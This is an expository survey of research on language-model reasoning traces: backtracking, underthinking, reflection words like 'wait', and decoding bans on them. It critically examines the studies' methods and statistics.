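| From | To calculation | To backtracking | To verification | To finalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Backtracking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Verification | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers compute summary statistics from such sequences. The backtracking density is the share of sentences whose role is backtracking, here 1 in 6. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next role from the current one. The calculation and verification rows each have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and the backtracking row has 0. The average, weighted by the number of transitions in each row, is 0.8 bits.

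These numbers depend on how the researchers label the sentences. If "Yes, 24" counted as verification, the average entropy would fall to 0.4 bits. Merging neighbouring sentences with the same role would make every transition certain and reduce the entropy to zero. A single label matters much less in a long trace, but a consistent labelling bias does not average out.

In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) merge neighbours in this way. They analysed 3,376 traces that a later version of R1 and one of its distilled models wrote for four programming tasks. Language models labelled the traces with eight kinds of action, and their labels agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa 0.816). The order of the actions depended on the task. When debugging, for example, the models typically gathered evidence, proposed a fix and checked it again.

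Yin and colleagues also had three LLM judges classify each trace as valid or invalid, and human annotators decided the uncertain cases. Valid traces tended to converge through verification, while invalid ones repeated redesign and reflection without converging. However, a trace counted as valid only if it was consistent and made coherent progress towards a solution, so one that went in circles was invalid almost by definition. The result therefore doesn't show whether going in circles leads to wrong answers.

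### Right and wrong traces on logic problems

Sourav and Balwani compared traces on Boolean satisfiability problems by whether the final answer was right, which a program could check. Each problem lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the model must decide whether any assignment of values meets them all. For example, "A or B" and "not-A or B" are satisfiable together because making B true meets both, while "A" and "not-A" contradict each other. A model that answered "satisfiable" also had to give an assignment that worked.

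For each model, the researchers chose difficulty levels at which it was right 30% to 90% of the time. They then compared right and wrong traces from the same model, prompt and satisfiable formula.

| Model | Backtracking density, wrong / right | Verification density, wrong / right | Length in characters, wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.9% / 2.1% | 59.7% / 62.7% | 3,449 / 3,208 |
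| Llama3-70B | 1.8% / 0.6% | 63.4% / 65.6% | 2,754 / 2,692 |
| OLMo2-13B | 3.2% / 0.9% | 72.8% / 79.9% | 2,107 / 2,319 |

Wrong traces contained more backtracking than correct ones in all three models. The difference was statistically clear in each model but was less than one sentence per trace. OLMo2's wrong traces were also shorter and contained less verification, but for the two Llama models the differences in length and verification could be due to chance.

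The paper puts more emphasis on a pattern it calls "premature verification collapse", in which a failing trace starts checking conditions early, repeats itself and stops too soon. The clearest evidence is a comparison of wrong traces by Llama3-8B with right traces by Qwen3-14B on the same formulas. Verification made up 61% of the sentences in the wrong traces and 49% in the right ones. But the two models have different styles, and within each model in the table, the wrong traces contained slightly less verification than the right ones. The pattern may therefore mostly reflect differences between Llama and Qwen. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that style may explain part of the gap and don't regard the pattern as universal.

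The backtracking result fits the earlier finding that traces with a higher failed-step fraction are less often correct. However, the Llama3 and OLMo2 models in the table are ordinary language models that work step by step when asked, and their traces averaged only 27 to 41 sentences. The result may not hold for the much longer traces of reasoning models. In addition, the labels came from a program that recognises roles by their wording, so it can miss a correction that isn't worded as one.

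Llama3-70B failed differently on unsatisfiable formulas, claiming in 80% of its completed answers at the chosen difficulty levels that the formula was satisfiable. In the wrong traces, the model mostly tried assignments and checked them, but showing that no assignment works requires splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. When the researchers told the model to do this, it corrected 44 of 52 wrong answers, compared with 6 of 52 when they only told it to try again.

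But the more detailed prompt also included a hint that the formula might be unsatisfiable and an instruction to try to prove this. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, and the researchers scored only the verdict, not the proof. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the hint rather than a better method.

### Where correct solutions appear in a trace

Role labels don't show whether an idea in the middle of a trace is any good. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) could check this because they used puzzles that a program can simulate. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other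 puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

Researchers at Apple prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out the full list of moves for every solution it considered. They extracted these solutions from its traces, ran each one through the simulator and recorded how far into the trace it appeared.

On simple puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and mostly found the correct one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stayed with an early wrong one. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, later solutions in the trace were no more accurate than earlier ones, and often less accurate. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly over the course of the trace, and with eight or more,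 it was near zero throughout.

The position is relative to the length of the whole trace, so it depends on both how long the model searches and how long it continues after finding the solution. A solution found after a short search would still count as late if the model stopped immediately.

The study became controversial because of another claim. The accuracy of every reasoning model it tested fell to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and near that point the models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that these failures were largely due to the design of the test:

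- The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the study had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures.
- Solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles don't fit into the output. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.
- When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they did so with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gave no exact figures and acknowledged that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is also a standard exercise that the models have probably seen in training.

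The token limit cannot directly explain most of the failures. Most models failed with eight disks or fewer, and the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and argued that the models stopped on their own before reaching the limit, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the models made illegal moves long before length could matter. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. The models also mostly failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. To rule out random sampling as the cause of the errors, the researchers ran R1 with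 randomness switched off. Its success rate with eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero.

This answers the objection about token limits well, but a model that has the right method and occasionally makes a mistake would also produce early errors. If each move had a 1% chance of being wrong, the first error would come around move 100 on average, and 1,023 correct moves in a row would be practically impossible. Switching off randomness does not prevent such mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the algorithm did not help, which fits this explanation. The failures on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles may therefore reflect unreliable execution more than an inability to find a solution.

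In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each output short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. They used only solvable versions of the river puzzle. The model reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back until everyone is over, so a larger puzzle only repeats the same pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much exploration a puzzle requires.

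These objections don't undermine the finding about where correct solutions appear on the easier puzzles, because the model could solve those. However, the finding is based on four puzzles and a single model from early 2025.

### Leaving an idea too early

Ordinary mathematics problems have no simulator that can check a half-finished idea, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, used LLM judges to study what they call underthinking, the tendency to abandon promising ideas before developing them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same term for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing, whereas the traces Wang and colleagues describe are unusually long.

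In one study, researchers had a model look for expressions such as "alternatively" and decide which marked a real strategy shift, where the trace abandons one method for another. They call the text between two shifts a thought. On AIME 2024, wrong responses by reasoning models contained on average 225% more tokens than right ones, and strategy shifts were 418% more frequent. The wrong and right responses were to different questions, so difficulty may account for much of the gap.

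Frequent shifts could mean that a model abandons good ideas or that it produces none. To find out which, Wang and colleagues gave two distilled R1 models the correct answer and had them judge whether each thought could lead to it. A thought counted as correct if either model expressed full confidence that it could. By this standard, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often near the beginning.

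The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a test on 90 thoughts, the judges wrongly accepted 18% of the incorrect ones. If such errors are independent, the judges have a 70% chance of accepting at least one thought in a response with six incorrect ones. They might also accept an early thought that only sets up the problem correctly, even if the model could not have made further progress.

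Wang and colleagues also defined an underthinking score. A model's score is the average over all its wrong responses, and the score for a single response is the share of its tokens that come after the first correct thought:

$$\text{score} = \frac{T - \hat{T}}{T}$$

*T* is the length of the response in tokens, and *T̂* is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first correct thought ended after 411, which gives a score of about 0.95. A response without a correct thought scores 0 because it had no good idea to abandon. R1 averaged 0.37 on AIME 2024 and 0.65 on the hardest problems in MATH-500.

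*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of thoughts shorter than a chosen threshold. One R1 response contained 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. With a threshold of 100 tokens, the count rose with problem difficulty on MATH-500 and was higher for wrong answers. But a longer trace can contain more short thoughts, so the count may partly measure length.

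Neither of these measures distinguishes underthinking from rumination, although the two are opposites in principle. A model that underthinks leaves an idea too soon, while one that ruminates keeps returning to the same idea. In the round-table trace, R1 had the right answer in its first cycle and later repeated a wrong calculation. If its final answer had been 240, its underthinking score would have been high, even if most of the remaining text had been rumination. The count of short thoughts has a similar problem, because R1's short cycles include both new ideas that it drops and old ones that it re-examines.

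Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models would do better if they stayed with a promising idea. When a model shifted strategy, a second model rated the thought that the first had just abandoned. If the rating was high, a program deleted the shift and inserted a prompt to explore the idea further. This raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The paper describes its results as averages over 32 responses, but every AIME score with the new method corresponds to a whole number of problems, which is what a single run would produce. The improvement depends on the second model's judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, so it doesn't show that persistence alone would help.

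## Self-reflection markers and what they indicate

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are the most visible sign that a model is reconsidering its work, and many studies use them to measure reflection. But the word "reflection" is often used for four different things. The marker is only the word or phrase that signals reconsideration. It may introduce an actual reflection, which need not change anything. A correction replaces something wrong with something right, and a strategy shift changes the method.

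The divisor problem shows how they can differ. Each of the four passages below is a reflection that could follow a candidate answer in a trace about the divisors of 360.

| Candidate so far | What the model writes next | Marker | Correction | Strategy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Wait, a divisor can also leave a prime out, so I add one to each exponent: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24." | Yes | Yes | No |
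| 24 | "Wait, let me check. 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Yes, 24." | Yes | No | No |
| 24 | "Wait, 1 and 360 don't count, so it's 22." | Yes | No, it adds an error | No |
| 6 | "Divisors come in pairs, from 1 × 360 to 18 × 20. That is 12 pairs, so 24." | No | Yes | Yes |

A marker can even occur without a reflection, for example in a problem about the average wait for a bus.

In real traces, "Wait" can introduce a redundant check or appear in reasoning that reaches the right answer and then abandons it. In one trace from *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ, gets 4 and confirms it by substitution. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure I didn't make a mistake" and repeats the same substitution. In another trace, about a skater who faces north and turns 2,250 degrees to her right, the model writes "Wait" four times and works out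 the correct direction, east. It then writes that "the solution" is west, apparently referring to a solution it made up, and gives a wrong final answer.

Some classification schemes separate these cases. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) distinguishes self-monitoring, which looks for errors in the current steps, from strategy regulation, which changes the overall approach. Its example of self-monitoring starts with "Wait" and ends with "So this is correct." *First Try Matters* (2025) sorts reflections by whether they change the candidate answer, and finds that most don't. Under the stricter grading rules in *THINK-Bench* (2025), a valid reflection must reach the right conclusion and use a new insight to find a mistake or verify the result. The second passage in the table would fail this test because it is repetition.

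### Counting keywords

The simplest way to detect reflection is to search for markers. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 17 terms, including "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again", and counted an output as reflective if it contained at least one. On MATH-500, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflection detected. This percentage depends on the list, which leaves out "let me check", "hold on" and "alternatively". The outputs came from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, although the paper describes them as DeepSeek-R1's.

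*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) applies the same one-match rule to a different list of markers, which includes "hold on", "let me check" and "verify". A trace whose only marker is "Let me check" therefore counts as reflective in this study but not in the other.

The one-match rule is also uninformative for long traces, because nearly all of them contain some marker. It classified almost 100% of the distilled model's outputs as reflective, so it can't distinguish a trace with one useful correction from a trace with thirty empty re-checks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no reasoning training, the rate was 0.6%, or three outputs in 500. The example that Zhu and colleagues show from this model is a numbered step headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". The heading matches the list, but it is weak evidence that the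 model revised anything.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts self-reflection markers only near the start of a sentence, which removes some false matches. It finds that "wait" and "but" are about as common after the model's answer has stopped changing as before.

Most markers that follow a candidate answer don't lead to a different one. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) locates the candidate answers in traces by three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one answer value, although the models stated it about five to nine times on average. Yet a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" came directly after at least half of all candidates except the last. These words may still have introduced corrections to intermediate steps, and the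 count leaves out corrections made before the first candidate. Such words followed the last candidate at most about 2% of the time, but this follows partly from the definition of "last", because a model that reconsiders will usually state its answer again.

Markers are also more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable each word was at the start of a new paragraph. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the average probability of "Wait" was 25.75% in wrong traces and 15.40% in right ones. For QwQ-32B, the word most associated with errors was "Alternatively" (17.75% in wrong traces and 7.81% in right ones), and "Wait" was not in the top five. What a marker indicates therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models use these words to turn a faulty trace towards the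 right answer, but traces that end in a wrong answer are poor evidence for that. Their comparison also mixes questions of different difficulty, so the words may just be more common on hard questions.

They also divided the uses of "wait" by position. When they cut a trace at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer, that probability often rose in one sudden jump. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". These labels describe timing, so a "rethink" need not correct anything. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found evidence that "wait" has different functions in a distilled R1 model. Features in the activations just before "wait" led to different kinds of continuation, such as restarting, recalling knowledge or double-checking.

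### Behaviours and right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues replaced keyword counts with labels for what the model does. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Eight of the models handle only text, and seven also take images. About half were reasoning models, which they call "thinking" models, and most of the others were "instruct" models, the ordinary kind trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours, four of which matter most here:

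- Self-correction means that the model explicitly revises an earlier statement. The definition doesn't require the revision to be right.
- Uncertainty acknowledgment means that it expresses doubt or confusion.
- Hypothesis testing means that it considers several possibilities.
- Confidence calibration means that its expressed certainty matches the strength of its reasoning.

To relate a behaviour *b* to correctness, they defined its Behavioral Lift:

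$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

For example, the judge found self-correction in 2,003 of the 8,282 traces by text-only models. About 1,428 of these (71.3%) were correct, compared with about 3,698 (58.9%) of the 6,279 traces without self-correction. The lift, which is the difference between these two rates, is +12.4 percentage points.

| Behaviour | Share of MATH-500 traces, thinking / instruct | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift |
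|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% / 67.9% | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% / 12.5% | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% / 12.8% | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 43.5% / 8.1% | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |

The accuracies and lifts cover all three text benchmarks: MATH-500, the logic test LogiQA2 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mostly amplifies behaviours that have little to do with right answers. Trace length doesn't fully explain the difference in frequency. When they sorted the text-only traces into five groups by length, self-correction, hypothesis testing and uncertainty were still more common in thinking models in every group except the shortest. The difference also appears before reinforcement learning. When two versions of OLMo-3 had learned only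 by imitation, self-correction appeared in 34.5% of the thinking version's traces and 1.0% of the instruct version's.

Pooling thinking and instruct models distorts the lifts somewhat. Uncertainty acknowledgment has a lift of −14.5 among thinking models and −24.4 among instruct models, but the pooled lift is −13.9, closer to zero than either. This can happen because thinking models express doubt far more often and are also right more often on average, which raises the pooled accuracy of traces that express doubt. Self-correction has a lift of +16.5 among thinking models and +5.5 among instruct models.

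Other work also links expressions of doubt with errors. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds more hedging in the wrong responses of distilled R1 models, and *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) finds more tentative wording in wrong explanations of how to classify classroom dialogue. But hedging is a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which examined answers rather than traces, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

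### The same question and larger models

Hard questions produce both doubt and errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared traces within each question. They sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without a behaviour from the accuracy of the traces with it. For example, if four of the five traces with a self-correction are right and one of the three without is right, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47. They averaged these differences over the problems that had traces of both kinds.

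| Behaviour | Thinking version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Self-correction | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.01 | −0.09 |

Expressing doubt made no difference to the thinking model's accuracy on a given question. The negative lift for doubt in the pooled data may therefore come largely from harder questions. A trace full of "I'm not sure" is no reason to trust this model's answer less than its other answers to the same question.

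Self-correction did almost as well as confidence calibration, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.20 to 0.33 and 0.25 to 0.36). This weakens the paper's main claim, because self-correction is one of the behaviours that thinking models show much more often. The result need not conflict with the earlier finding that a higher review ratio goes with lower accuracy, because the review ratio measures how much of a trace goes over old material, whereas the self-correction label records whether the model revised anything at all. A trace with one brief correction has the label and can still have a low review ratio.

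The value of self-correction appears to shrink in larger models. In the Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models, the lift from self-correction on the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion. Self-correction appeared in a similar share of the thinking models' traces at both sizes (64.0% and 61.3%). Nyandwi and colleagues report a similar decline for text-only models.

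Part of this drop again comes from pooling thinking and instruct models. At 2 billion parameters, the thinking model was right 72.0% of the time and the instruct model 53.7%, and nearly all the self-correction came from the thinking model. These differences alone would produce a lift of about 12 points, even if self-correction made no difference within either model. At 32 billion, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the same calculation gives about 1 point. Without this effect, the lift would fall from roughly 18 points to 5. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so they have less to correct.

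### Recovery after failures

A correction can help only if something has gone wrong, so Nyandwi and colleagues also looked at traces with failures. The judge marked seven kinds of failure in text-only traces, including factual errors, invalid inferences and skipped steps. The recovery rate is the share of traces with at least one failure that still reach the right answer:

$$\text{Recovery} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one failure})$$

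| Benchmark | Recovery rate, thinking / instruct | Lucky guesses among all traces, thinking / instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% / 17.8% | 7.9% / 3.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% / 6.3% | 6.6% / 2.7% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1% / 24.5% | 4.4% / 11.8% |

The paper interprets this as evidence that thinking models become more accurate by recovering from mistakes, except on LogiQA2, where it says quickly recognizing an argument's form works better.

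One of the seven failures is the "lucky guess", defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery, although the model may never have noticed a mistake. Lucky guesses make up most of the recoveries. Thinking models were right on 81.4% of MATH-500 problems, and both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time when the judge found no failure. Together with the recovery rate, these figures imply that about 12% of the thinking models' traces were right despite a failure. Lucky guesses were 7.9% of traces, or about two thirds of those recoveries. For instruct models on LogiQA2, the same calculation gives a share of about nine in ten. The recovery rate is therefore a poor measure of how often models find and repair their mistakes.

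Among 4,778 traces with a failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher when the model had corrected itself. This sample covers only part of the dataset, since the judge found at least one invalid inference in 7,143 traces. The association also follows partly from the definitions. If a trace contains an error but still ends with a sound solution, the model has usually revised the error. The result fits the idea that corrections matter most after mistakes, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers they prevent.

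### Did the judge's knowledge of the answer affect the labels?

GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled each trace. This could strongly affect the labels for confidence calibration, because a judge that has the correct answer will tend to rate the reasoning behind a wrong answer as weak and any confidence in it as excessive. The labels would then partly reflect whether the answer was right.

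This appears to have happened. The judge labelled 84.7% of the right traces as calibrated but only 0.6% of the wrong ones, or about 18 of 3,150, even though 30.8% of the wrong traces acknowledged uncertainty. If the label measured only whether confidence matched the reasoning, many traces with weak reasoning and suitable doubt should have qualified. In the usual sense, a well-calibrated model that is 70% sure is wrong 30% of the time. The lift of +79.6 is therefore weak evidence that calibrated language predicts correctness.

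Comparing traces within each question doesn't remove this problem, because the judge still knew which of the eight traces were right. Self-correction could be affected too, if the judge recognised revisions more readily when the final answer was right. Uncertainty acknowledgment is less susceptible to this bias, because a judge can mostly identify it from the wording.

To check GPT-4o's labels, Nyandwi and colleagues had three other language models label 600 of the MATH-500 traces. Kappa was 0.71 to 0.79 for uncertainty acknowledgment, 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction and 0.56 to 0.81 for confidence calibration. The researchers also reviewed 120 traces by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 labels (kappa 0.90). These results make it unlikely that the labels are peculiar to GPT-4o. But judges who all know the answer can agree because they know it, and the researchers report no run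 with the answer hidden, which would test this directly. They also flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and found the ranking of behaviours largely unchanged. This check covers careless errors, but not the consistent bias in one direction that knowing the answer would cause.

The lucky guesses are better evidence that the calibration label doesn't simply copy correctness, because the judge labelled only 3.4% of them as calibrated, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. However, the judge decided in one pass whether the reasoning was sound and whether the confidence matched it, so both labels may reflect a single overall impression of the trace.

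The researchers also trained probes to predict the labels from Qwen3-4B's activations. Given one trace with the calibration label and one without, the thinking model's probe identified the labelled one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well (77%) among traces with right answers. The label therefore corresponds to some difference between traces beyond correctness, but that difference could be the ease of the problem or the tidiness of the solution. The researchers couldn't run the same test on wrong traces because too few had the label.

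The last check tested two prompts on the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. The first asked the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant knowledge and notice missing information. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 90.6%. The second asked it to express doubt at every step, which lowered accuracy to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose 3.6 points with the first prompt and fell 12.1 points with the second, while on GPQA neither change was statistically clear. Forcing a model to express doubt can therefore lower its accuracy, although doubt it expresses unprompted may not. The gain from the first prompt is harder to attribute to calibration, because the share of MATH-500 traces with the calibration label rose only from 58.6% to 62.0% and the prompt changed several other things at once.

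## Suppressing and inserting reflection words

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" in 6,023 responses by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. They found twice as many in wrong responses as in right ones, which fits the earlier results on markers. The words may cause the errors, or the model may write them because it has already made a mistake. In the second case, banning the words would leave the mistakes in place and remove the attempts to fix them.

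One observation favours the second explanation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled from a reasoning model until its traces stayed under a chosen length, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as they raised the limit. On one problem that the model solved under the tighter limit but not under a looser one, the short trace went straight to the right approach, while the long one backtracked a lot. The researchers suggest that long traces tend to be the ones where the model made mistakes early on. But they compared traces on only one problem, and finding out what reflection words do requires an intervention.

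### Banning words as the model writes

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, called a logit. The probability of token *i* is then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To ban a word, a program sets its logit to a very large negative number at every step. This reduces the word's probability to practically zero and raises the probabilities of the other tokens proportionally.

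| Next word | Probability | Probability with "Wait" banned |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 50% | 0% |
| "Let" (as in "Let me check") | 20% | 40% |
| "So" | 20% | 40% |
| "Therefore" | 10% | 20% |

The ban lowers the chance of a check here from 70% to 40%, but it doubles the chance that the model starts one with "Let me check".

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They banned 17 words that were frequent in QwQ-32B's traces and the tokens that contain them, except unsuitable matches such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"). The list includes "wait", "hmm", "check" and "verify", but also everyday words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any", so NoWait interferes with more than reflection.

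The table shows accuracy without and with NoWait, and the change in length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics contest than AIME, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a Microsoft model.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
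| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

The savings in tokens are substantial, but the changes in accuracy on AIME are too small to interpret. Each figure comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a difference of two percentage points is only three answers out of 150. Some of the gains in accuracy may also come from traces that now finish before the limit of 32,768 tokens.

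Banning reflection words harms accuracy much less than removing the thinking does. Prompting Qwen3-32B to skip its thinking lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 81.3% to 25.3%.

NoWait clearly reduced accuracy in some of the paper's own tests, although the paper says it works "without compromising model utility". Two vision-language models became less accurate on all four image benchmarks. The worst case was Kimi-VL on EMMA-mini, where traces shrank by 60% and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

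Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in the smaller Qwen3 models to distillation, which Qwen3-32B did not go through. But Qwen3-32B is also more than twice as large as any of them, so size could explain the difference just as well.

A model can still check its work under NoWait. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B with NoWait noticed that one root of an equation was invalid, discarded it and verified its solution in both original equations. Without NoWait, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. This suggests that the ban removes repetition and leaves the useful checks, but it is only one example, and the study measures tokens and accuracy, not how many checks remain.

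### The thinking-token penalty

Ding and colleagues tested a similar ban that covered eight terms on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The terms were "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". They call this the thinking-token penalty and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Benchmark | Score without / with the penalty | Mean tokens without / with the penalty |
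|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.2 / 77.7 | 3,760 / 2,547 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.0 / 43.8 | 5,992 / 4,081 |
| Minerva | 29.3 / 27.7 | 4,821 / 2,392 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.8 / 20.1 | 7,410 / 5,694 |
| AMC | 55.4 / 57.2 | 5,812 / 3,956 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4 / 18.8 | 7,277 / 5,053 |

The paper reports that with the penalty, responses were 30.6% shorter and the average score rose slightly, from 43.9 to 44.0. However, the six scores in its table average 41.5 without the penalty and 40.9 with it, and four of the six fell. The loss is small, but the test's token limit also gave the penalty an advantage. On AIME, responses without the penalty averaged more than 7,200 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit before giving an answer.

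In the paper's error analysis, excessive reflection and truncation accounted for 86% of failures without the penalty and 37% with it. Since accuracy did not improve, other failures must have become more common. The penalty saved tokens, but it apparently replaced many unfinished traces with finished ones that were wrong.

Ding and colleagues also found that using one of these words makes more of them likely. They inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" was about 100 times higher than before. It could still be small if it started out tiny, but the result helps to explain why these words cluster, and why a high count doesn't necessarily mean that the model found many reasons to reconsider.

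### Banning only the checks that confirm

Banning every "wait" removes useful corrections as well as empty reflections. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only reflections that affirm earlier content in the trace. They had a language model label the reflections in 500 traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The model's labels were correct 80.6% of the time on a sample that they labelled by hand.

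The first word of a self-affirming reflection had a lower probability, on average, than the first word of other reflections. Liu and colleagues therefore banned "wait" only where the model gave it a probability below a set threshold. A threshold of 0.3 blocks only low-probability uses, while 0.9 allows only those with a very high probability. They judged that a threshold of up to 0.3 would mostly spare the other reflections, although the probabilities of the two groups overlap.

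The table shows the average changes over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Threshold 0.3: length / accuracy | Threshold 0.9: length / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −6.5% / +0.3 points | −18.7% / −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.7% / +1.5 | −17.2% / −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.6% / +0.7 | −12.2% / −1.0 |
| QwQ-32B | −2.6% / 0.0 | −9.6% / −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.7% / −0.2 | −8.4% / −0.6 |

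The paper's main savings, 8.4% to 18.7%, come from thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the model. At 0.3, where the method is most selective, it saves little. At 0.9, all five models lost accuracy on AIME 2024, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Any one of these losses could be due to chance, but losses in all five models suggest that the stricter ban also removes checks needed for hard problems.

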